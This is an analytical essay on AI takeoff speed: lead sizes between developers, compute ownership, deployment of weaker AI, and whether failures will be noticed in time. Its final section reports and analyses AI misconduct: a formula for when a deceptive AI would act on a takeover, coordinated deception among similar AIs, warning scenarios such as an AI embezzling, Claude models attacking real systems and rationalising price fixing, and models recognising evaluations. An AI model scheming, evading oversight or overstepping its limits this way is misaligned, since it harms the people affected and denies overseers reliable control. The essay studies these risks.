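The table below applies this to the faster pace in the earlier example. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead and gains 500 each year. Some of these are public, and the leader discovers and hoards the rest. The follower has only the public ideas and finds none of its own, which is the assumption most favourable to the leader. The last column shows how long the leader needs to build the three-year lead that Kokotajlo's argument requires at ten times the old speed.

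| Share of the leader's new ideas that are public | Lead at the start | Lead after one year | Time until the lead is three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 years | 0.33 years | 25 years |
| 70% | 0.29 years | 0.71 years | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |

If 90% of ideas are public, hoarding the rest is nearly useless, because takeoff would be over long before the leader was three years ahead. If half are public, the leader could gain that three-year lead in under three years. A company doing 30% of the important research would need more than six years in this example, but Kokotajlo still thought it would probably gain a decisive advantage if it had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The example leaves out the possibility that the company's hoarded ideas help it find new ones faster, which people expect to happen when AI does AI research.

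A commenter asked whether power might depend on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". His formula for the necessary lead already seems to assume that ideas are what count. The necessary lead is 1,500 ideas whether it takes 30 years at 50 ideas a year or three years at 500, so a leader that is 100 ideas ahead has a fifteenth of what it needs at either speed. If that is right, faster progress by itself neither helps nor hurts the leader, and its position depends on whether its hoard of ideas grows.

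Slow leaks would then help the leader a lot. Suppose every secret leaks after two years. A company that discovers ten secrets a year will be about 20 secrets ahead of its rivals, and one that discovers 100 a year will be about 200 ahead. Another commenter on the retraction made roughly this point. Kokotajlo agreed that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as the technology, but he wasn't sure this was enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead.

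The leader's position is worse if what matters is how far ahead it is in time rather than in ideas. A project that is ten weeks ahead has only ten weeks to build factories, move soldiers or win over officials, and none of these becomes ten times faster just because research does. Which kind of lead matters probably depends on how someone tries to take power. An attacker can use a new way of breaking into computers within hours, so a lead in ideas might be enough for that, but conquering a continent takes much longer. Kokotajlo said that if the number of years a country needed to be ahead had fallen in proportion to the rising pace of invention, that would be good evidence that ideas matter. Nobody in the discussion had data on this.

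Christiano had conceded more than Kokotajlo expected. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He didn't think it plausible for a smaller actor such as a company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the United States government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery rather than war, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

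Less of the original disagreement remains than the retraction might suggest. Kokotajlo gave up his argument that an ordinary lead would become decisive when progress sped up, but Christiano had already accepted that a country could gain a decisive lead without any sudden jump. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a company that is far ahead in AI can get political control of its country.

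### How close the leading developers are

Data on the gaps between developers were scarce in 2019 but are now plentiful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October with 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

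Another finding from Epoch AI gives a rough conversion from index points into time. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January, the open-weight models had been an average of eight points, or four months, behind. At two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind Anthropic and OpenAI. This directly supports the step from smooth progress to a small lead, at least for three companies at one moment.

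The order can change quickly. The Gemini model that Google released in early September scored only 157, so Google closed most of its gap in about a month. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the old record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the recent trend. Even so, five points is only about ten weeks of progress at the same rough rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so the new record does not contradict the premise that nobody makes a large jump.

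It is harder to decide whether a ten-week lead is small. Such a lead doesn't seem to give anyone a decisive advantage today, but if Christiano's comparison is right, being ten weeks early to AGI would be like being about six years early to aeroplanes. These scores also cover only released models, and a developer may be further ahead with an unreleased one.

The number of developers near the frontier depends on how "near" is defined. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and described the market for open-weight models as far more crowded. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is therefore a reasonable guide to how far behind the larger group of developers is.

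*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to have reached its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had started roughly two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

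The date of the comparison matters because an open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's measure gives the time since the leader was at Kimi's current level, while Kokotajlo's model concerns the time Moonshot will need to reach the leader's current level. These are the same only if Moonshot follows the leader's path at the leader's old pace.

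The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which matters more than most abilities if someone is trying to take power. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171.

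Those two models from April are a good test of how rivals fare after a leader makes an unusually large advance. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described them as some of the largest jumps in AI cyber capability the institute had seen. The study found that open-weight models from the first half of 2026 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether later ones would match the April jumps. Six months after April, GLM-5.3 had nearly done so. A jump of that size therefore gave the leaders a lead of a little over half a year over open-weight developers, and a much shorter one over each other.

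Other measures give different results. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that put Kimi at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. By that measure, an open-weight developer was already second in the world. But *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers prepare for them. If so, headline scores make the followers look closer than they are.

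These lags are also some evidence about what share of ideas is public. Kokotajlo's corrected model implies that if nearly all ideas were public, followers' delays should shrink as progress speeds up. Bogaart and colleagues reported that scores on the main index have risen faster since companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December was again about three. The delay hasn't clearly shrunk, which suggests that the leaders keep quite a lot of their ideas private or have something else that the followers lack, such as computing power. The lag that AISI measured in cybersecurity did fall, however, so the evidence is not strong.

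Open-weight models also spread AI to many more people than could ever develop it. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone who can download such a model has a serious ability to cause harm, even if the frontier is six months ahead. But they may still be unable to build the next model themselves or to restrain a leading developer, which has better models and far more computers.

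### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving their customers. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI's total grew from about 386,000 to 1,743,000 during the year, or roughly 4.5 times. If the leader is growing at that rate, a gap in computing power converts into time like this:

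lead in years = log(leader's computing power / follower's) / log(4.5)

| Developer | Estimated use, in H100s | 90% range | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 8 |

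The last column uses the central estimates, and Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had almost three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, a lead equal to only about eight months of OpenAI's growth. Here the fast pace keeps leads short in clock time, as Kokotajlo's correction predicts. But if the two companies had equally good models, OpenAI could still run nearly three times as many copies, so a short lead in time doesn't mean rivals are equally strong.

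The order may also have changed since. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending was growing only threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Spending on this scale makes Kokotajlo's idea of a company that hoards everything and sells nothing seem much less plausible than it did in 2019. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, which a rich parent company could cover. Anthropic now spends ten times that in a quarter. A company spending this much could still hide its methods while selling access, but it could hardly withdraw from the economy for five years.

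Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google alone has around a quarter of everything chipmakers have sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, which supports Christiano's point that AI projects depend on trade.

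In principle, this gives someone other than a rival developer a way to check the leader. A company that owns data centres could cut off a tenant that seemed dangerous, even if the owner's own AI was much worse. But owners have good reasons not to. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its own AI developer. So far, rivals near the frontier seem as likely to supply each other as to restrain each other. The last step of the argument assumes that they would switch from supplying to restraining in time.

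The number of developers near the frontier also depends on how concentrated computing power is. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so others still have enough to build large systems. But the same analysis suggests that the top companies may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, everyone else could drop out, even if the frontier keeps improving smoothly and the two or three best developers stay very close.

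If Christiano is right that a major power could pull ahead but a company couldn't, gaps between countries matter more than gaps between companies. Bogaart and colleagues reported that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All five developers in the table belong to American companies. They may keep one another in check while they are separate, but they couldn't do the same to a government that took control of all five.

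China's best public model is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure, even though the country has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. This is the strongest current evidence that a country can stay close to the frontier without matching the leader's resources. But it comes from a period when companies publish some of their research and sell access to their best models. If Chinese developers stay close partly by learning from that research and those models, the gap could widen once a government took over the leading American projects, funded them through taxes and stopped them from publishing or selling anything.

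## From smooth progress to wide use of weaker AI first

Chinese developers can learn from American models only while American companies let outsiders use them. The expectation that people will use weaker AI widely before dangerous AI exists also depends on companies allowing this access. Smooth progress ensures at most that weaker systems will exist first. For people to be using them, the systems must also be useful enough that people will pay for them, developers must choose to sell them, and buyers must put them to work before anyone builds something much stronger.

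A company can build an AI without releasing it, release it without attracting many users, and attract many users without changing the economy much. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, only some of its own staff could use that model.

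*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses "capabilities takeoff" for the improvement in what AI can do and "impact takeoff" for the growth of its effects. Deployment decisions and bottlenecks matter much more for impact than for capabilities. AI Impacts collected evidence mostly about capabilities, but Christiano's criterion is about impact. He therefore also had to argue that companies would release weaker AI and that customers would adopt it.

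### Half the money, six months earlier

Some precursors are useless. AI Impacts gave the example of half a word processor, and considered whether AGI might similarly improve steadily for a time without being useful. But it also observed that new technology can usually help people before it can replace them, although less efficiently. An AI that gets half of a program right may be worth paying for if a programmer can fix the rest.

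Christiano thought investors would fund weaker AI systems early, because for half the cost of a world-dominating AI they could get a merely transformative one six months sooner and earn enormous profits in between.

These profits depend on how quickly customers can start using the AI:

profit before the successor arrives = monthly earnings × (months until successor − months to deploy) − cost

Suppose the weaker AI costs $50 billion and earns $20 billion a month once customers are using it. If customers can start using it immediately, the investors are $70 billion ahead after six months. If deployment takes five months, they get only one month of earnings and are $30 billion behind. They break even if deployment takes three and a half months. This calculation slightly understates Christiano's case, since the weaker AI can keep earning after a better one appears, and its developer learns something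 by building it. But the investment argument is much stronger if deployment is fast.

Yudkowsky objected that a slightly weaker AI might exist without persuading anyone to invest, because the result exciting enough to make a board spend $100 million on scaling might come only from the next system. That worry was reasonable in 2021 but is much less so now that leading developers spend billions of dollars a quarter, although investors could still overlook an unfamiliar method.

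He accepted that precursors could make money, and that a company might do very well selling a superhuman translator for six months. But he objected that this wouldn't double the world economy or stop the next system from killing everyone.

Christiano also applied his argument to military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, someone could have spent less on an earlier, weaker AI, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it to seize what the later developer had. In this version, only an army needs to use the weaker AI. So the investment argument is a reason to expect someone to build and use precursors, but the public gets them only if selling them is the most attractive use.

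Around 2023, a supporter of slow takeoff tried to turn AI revenue into evidence. On the supporter's view, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time growth became explosive. On the rival view they would be earning less, but nobody had specified how much less. The supporter therefore treated every tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion as an equally likely place for the explosion to begin. There are six such steps, and each one that AI revenue passes without an explosion should move people towards slow takeoff:

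increase in the odds of slow takeoff = 1 / (1 − steps passed / 6)

At $1 billion a year, revenue has passed two steps and the odds have risen by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion a year, it has passed four steps and the odds have tripled.

A sceptic replied that believing in fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of existing AI, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Translation is a $60-billion-a-year industry, so people could have foreseen long ago that ordinary AI would earn a billion dollars. The sceptic thought language models might become about as important as the internet and then level off, while a different kind of AI became dangerous. Billions of people could then be using weaker AI that wasn't a precursor of the dangerous kind, and their experience with it might be of little help in dealing with that kind.

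The supporter answered that if AI kept getting more useful every year, a fundamental divide between the two kinds would become harder to believe in. This seems right so far. The sceptic expected language models to level off while still mainly assisting skilled people, but OpenAI describes the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture as general-purpose. The specific odds mean much less, because they come from a range that the supporter chose for the other side.

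### Whether buyers can keep up

One argument for a sudden change is that people adopt today's AI slowly but would adopt very powerful AI fast, perhaps because it could largely install itself. Christiano replied that between the two there will be AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy.

Yudkowsky thought most of the delay came from regulators and from companies that are slow to change, and had little to do with AI. If people wanted to double the world economy, he said, they could already open borders and build more houses. Those things are often illegal, and "so will be AIs building houses". Flawless machine translation could arrive years before AGI, but most barriers to trade and to hiring abroad aren't about language. He expected these delays to last until an AI could ignore the rules altogether, and its effects would then arrive all at once.

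Even if Christiano is right that the delay before an AI is widely used shrinks gradually, the time between one AI and a much better one may shrink too. For example, each generation might spread twice as fast as the last, but its successor might arrive in a quarter of the time.

| Generation | Time to spread | Time until a much better AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 years | 8 years |
| Second | 2 years | 2 years |
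| Third | 1 year | 6 months |

The first generation is in wide use for four years before the second exists. The second has only just come into wide use when the third arrives, and the third is out of date before half its buyers have it. Deployment gets faster at every step, as Christiano predicted, but wide use still falls behind development. For weaker AI to be in wide use first, deployment has to speed up about as much as development does.

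AI Impacts had a different reason to expect gradual adoption. A company that writes a better audio player could copy it onto every computer in the world almost at once. But most computers already have a player that is only slightly worse, so people switch gradually and the new one makes little difference to each of them. This explains why adoption would be smooth once many people had some AI, but it doesn't show that they will have any, because it assumes that a slightly worse version is already widespread.

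Hosted AI also differs from an audio player because the company can change the model behind a chatbot for all its customers on the same day, without them installing anything. This makes Christiano's fast deployment more plausible, but it also means that once weak AI is widely used, a much stronger one could reach everyone quickly through the same service. The change would be gradual for users only if the company didn't skip the versions in between.

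### AI outside the laboratories

More than a billion people now use AI, so the premise that developers would sell weaker precursors and people would use them has held up well. The regulators Yudkowsky cited as an obstacle have not prevented this, probably because nobody needs a permit to ask a chatbot for help with a letter or a program. His argument about the economy has held up better, since world economic growth is still ordinary.

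A count of users includes people who ask one question a month, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better test of whether AI can do paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In their tests, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

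Steady improvement on a test like this can still make AI worth buying rather suddenly. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $500 for a project, and it costs $50 to have an AI try it first and to check the result. The client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails, so:

average saving = success rate × $500 − $50

| Success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$37.50 |
| 21% | $55 |
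| 41.3% | $156.50 |

The client should start using AI once it succeeds 10% of the time. In October 2025 even the best agent was far below that rate, but thirteen months later at least three models were far above it. Real clients have different prices and checking costs, so they wouldn't all switch at the same time. But a business that takes two years to choose a system, train its staff and rewrite its contracts could have rejected AI for good reasons in 2025 and still be acting on that decision.

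The index also measures what AI can do, not how many clients use it, so 41.3% on paid projects is consistent with ordinary growth figures if most buyers haven't yet adopted AI. Such a lag would roughly match what Yudkowsky predicted about adoption, but Christiano can reply that the models good enough to matter have existed for only a few months.

### AI inside the laboratories

Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a prototype. He reasoned that turning a prototype into a product takes so much work that the best prototypes will be much more advanced than anything on sale. The developers might see obvious commercial uses for their discovery but run out of time to sell it.

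A developer may also have a better use for a new model than selling it. One participant in the takeoff debate suggested that a research group with a promising new kind of AI might first use it for AI research, because its programmers already understand that field and can start without marketing or product design. Another participant pointed out that the state of the world before an intelligence explosion depends on which jobs are easiest to automate. If an AI researcher is easier to build than an AI teacher, the explosion might begin while schools look much as they always have. Deployment also takes time, so an AI that can diagnose patients in a laboratory would not reach every hospital until long afterward.

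Christiano didn't expect AI research to be automated last. In 2021 he said that the crazy period before takeoff would include hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on automating it. Investors would pay largely in the hope of future profits, though he thought there would probably be trillions of dollars in revenue too. This makes his picture more realistic but weakens the link between investment and public use. If investors will fund years of internal research in the hope of later profits, a developer has less need of customers for each model along the way.

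OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone inside the company in October completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failing 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so these figures don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research.

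The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth in a day. Few outside customers could justify spending even the median amount, but OpenAI pays its own computing costs rather than list prices, and it gains more than most buyers would from faster AI research.

Research is also where internal use has grown fastest. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, rose 56-fold among researchers between November 2025 and June 2026. It rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. But OpenAI was selling Codex to the public throughout those months. So far it hasn't had to choose between using AI for research and selling it.

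A developer could also keep a model secret to avoid interference. Yudkowsky imagined a group whose AI could do remarkable things, but not enough to secure the group's position or save the world. Showing the AI to anyone would attract the attention of people who could interfere, so the group would wait. He also thought that sensible developers would avoid transforming the world until they could do something to stop it from ending. The public would then be least likely to see the strongest precursors.

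Something similar may now be happening because of caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

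Weaker AI is still in wide use before stronger AI, so on a literal reading the claim survives. But people find the claim reassuring because they assume that the AI they use is close to the most powerful AI there is. How close it is depends on how long developers wait:

distance behind the frontier = pace of progress × delay before release

At the rough pace of two points a month on Epoch AI's index, a model that reaches the public after a year is about 24 points behind the frontier. If progress doubles in speed, the gap becomes 48 points. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual gap. Competition limits it, because a rival that catches up can release a similar model, but only if the rival doesn't have the same fears about release.

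### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has made wide use of weaker AI a policy. Under "iterative deployment", it releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to prepare for the next.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave two main reasons for the policy. The company would learn by running its models in the real world, and everyone else would get time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also thought that more use of AI would generally do good, and that wider access would help decentralise power. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

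In the same statement, OpenAI said it expected that even if the transition started slowly, it would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". This is a problem for the policy because the lessons would matter most in those stages, when the company and its customers would have the least time to learn them.

Two years later, OpenAI explicitly tied the policy to continuous progress in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, it argued, the way to make the next system safe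 is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless incontrovertible evidence showed that it was an immediate danger. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean and objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on assumptions the company hasn't proved.

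MIRI's question is a good one, because deploying one system helps make the next one safe only if the two are alike in the ways that matter and the developer has time to apply what it learned. The lessons also have to outweigh the harm people do with the released model. Smooth progress makes the systems more likely to be alike, but we can infer little from it about how much time the developer will have or how much harm people will do. OpenAI itself cautioned that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

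*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction by two outsiders of the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy. It adds an argument for releasing models even when they are somewhat risky. If a developer withholds a model, someone else may release something similar later, and the AI available to the public will then improve in a bigger jump. With the earlier figures, monthly releases would improve publicly available AI by two points at a time, while a developer that released nothing for a year would then improve it by 24 points at once, even if progress in the laboratory were identical.

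So the smoothness that users experience is partly the result of a policy rather than a property of the technology. The post also suggests that a leading developer might do well to move faster now, using up spare computing power so that nobody can make a sudden leap with it later. A commenter replied that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They can choose to go faster, but they may give up time and get nothing in return.

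By July 2026, OpenAI was using "iterative deployment" to describe a process that involved no release. In its account of the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, OpenAI wrote that it had begun with limited, monitored use by its own staff. When the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. It said iterative deployment had let it find these gaps before more people had the model.

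This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, and it keeps one of the two benefits OpenAI described in 2023, which is that the developer learns from real use. But people outside the company get no practice with the model, and regulators see only what the company decides to publish. A developer could follow this version of the policy until it built superintelligence, while the public still used much weaker AI.

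OpenAI had already written in 2025 that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. New medicines and software made by the AI could then spread through the economy and even double world output in four years. That would satisfy Christiano's criterion even if no one outside the company had used the AI.

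## From wide use to failures seen in time

So many people use AI that plenty of them will see it go wrong. It is tempting to conclude that dangerous failures will show up first in weak systems, while people can still do something about them. Anyone who relies on this has to believe five things:

1. Weaker AI fails in the ways that dangerous AI would.
2. Someone notices.
3. They trace the failure to the right cause.
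4. Enough time remains to act.
5. People do something that fits the problem.

If each of these has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, a particular failure leads to a good response only about a third of the time. Three failures would raise the probability of at least one good response to about 70% if their outcomes were independent. They probably aren't, because a developer that misreads one failure may well misread the next in the same way.

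Smooth progress supports the first premise because it makes each system more like the one before. It supports the fourth only if the progress is also slow, and it has little to do with the other three.

### Time to respond

In 2018, Christiano claimed that a slow takeoff would make AI's importance obvious and leave some time to respond. This claim covers less than the five premises. For example, an investor could find it obvious that AI will transform the world and respond only by buying shares. Christiano also warned that people could easily waste the time unless they prepared.

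Alexander left that warning out of his 2022 summary, but some later writers kept it. An essay on an online forum concluded that a slow takeoff was probably safer, but that some of the benefits would depend on competent institutions or luck.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more careful claim in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He argued that, other things being equal, a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger and means that fewer people are paying attention. This claim is only comparative, so a slow takeoff could give people more time than a fast one and still not give them enough.

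In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not cause a catastrophe, even without extra work by people who worry about the long-term future. One of his reasons was that gradual development would let people correct AI systems as problems appeared. He also expected AI researchers to fix the underlying problems rather than patch the symptoms and release the system again.

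Fixing problems as they appear requires surviving each of them. Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them. If a developer takes fifty steps, each with a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 40%.

### Failures that an AI has reason to hide

Yudkowsky's first objection is that an AI will not act if it expects its operators to catch it. He also thought the operators would misread the early signs. In his discussion with Christiano, he described a weaker AI that has partly worked out what its operators dislike and avoids doing it where they can see. He expected them to be pleased, thinking it had learned to behave. If they did understand and stopped to fix it, he expected someone else to carry on.

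The objection needs only an AI that weighs its chances. Such an AI acts when its chance of success is higher than:

loss if caught / (gain if it succeeds + loss if caught)

Suppose that, compared with waiting, the AI would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. It then needs at least a 90% chance of success before it acts. If its chance in five successive years is 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 95%, it behaves perfectly for four years and acts in the fifth, even though its abilities never jumped.

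A less patient AI would give people a warning by trying something that will probably fail. It may do this if its developer is about to replace it with an AI that has different aims, because it then has little to gain by waiting and little to lose by acting. Whether this happens depends on how much AI systems resemble each other.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would be very similar to one another. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run many copies. Most organisations will then pay to use that AI instead of training their own, and the few that do compete will probably copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also build new systems by modifying old ones or using them to help. Hubinger therefore expected AI systems at any given time to be about equally well aligned,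 regardless of how fast takeoff was or how many organisations took part.

He thought this made a warning of deception unlikely. If one AI is deceptive, the others will be too, and they can cooperate and wait until they can all turn on people at once. An AI that faces replacement has no need to panic if its successor will probably want the same things.

Shah disagreed in the comments. He accepted that the underlying methods might be similar, but he expected companies to train AI for very different jobs. He also thought that getting no warning would imply a discontinuity, because AI systems would collectively have to go from hardly being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a successful takeover.

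Kokotajlo replied that it would not. An AI's abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to know whether a takeover would work could all improve smoothly. But if the AI could deceive people and tell whether a takeover would work before it was able to carry one out, its first attempt would succeed. He compared this to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain may get no warning, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

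Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world. But he pointed out that people deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. An AI might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Shah estimated the chance of warnings of various sizes, assuming that there was no discontinuity, that AI systems capable of deliberately doing that much damage were already doing a lot of work, and that nobody had yet solved the problem.

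| Size of the warning | Shah's example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation | An AI assistant falsely says it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| A lot of damage and huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building, having hidden the plan from its own users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | None | 20% |

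By the end, they disagreed mainly about what the smaller warnings would achieve. Kokotajlo expected them to make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah thought they could persuade experts, and that even deception found in a laboratory might be enough. Hubinger counted a failure as a warning only if an AI in actual use had caused obvious harm.

Kokotajlo's logic seems right, so people should not count on seeing a failed takeover first. But his argument covers only AI that is good at judging its own chances, and the failures of 2026 look nothing like patient scheming. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Three of the four models attacked real systems while treating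 them as part of a simulation or an exercise, often despite good evidence that the systems were real.

Anthropic described two faults. One was biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It had already reported milder forms of both. In a simulated business, for instance, an earlier model had found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

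This is fairly good evidence for the first premise, at least for recklessness. A mild fault appeared in harmless settings before a worse form appeared in a harmful one. Breaking into a company's computers is also a crime, so the incidents reached the second level of Shah's table, although his example there was deception. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no aim beyond the assigned task, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a deceptive AI would also reveal itself early.

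### Who noticed

Most of the incidents came to light because people searched for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did and wrote) and found three break-ins. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

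Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Nobody could have read that many transcripts, so confidence in the result depends partly on how well one AI can recognise another's misbehaviour.

An outside tester, the UK AISI, found a further case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what was allowed in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time, and published a report on the incident. Fried and Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

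All of this is better than Yudkowsky might have expected, but it depended on companies searching their own records and publishing what they found, and had little to do with wide public use. The break-ins happened in tests, where the models ran without the safeguards that public versions have. If developers keep more of their strongest models for internal use, fewer outsiders will be able to notice problems.

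Anthropic's tests before release missed the severe misalignment that the configuration mistake revealed, because the company had never given a model a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Tests will also become less informative if models recognise them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening. In an AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

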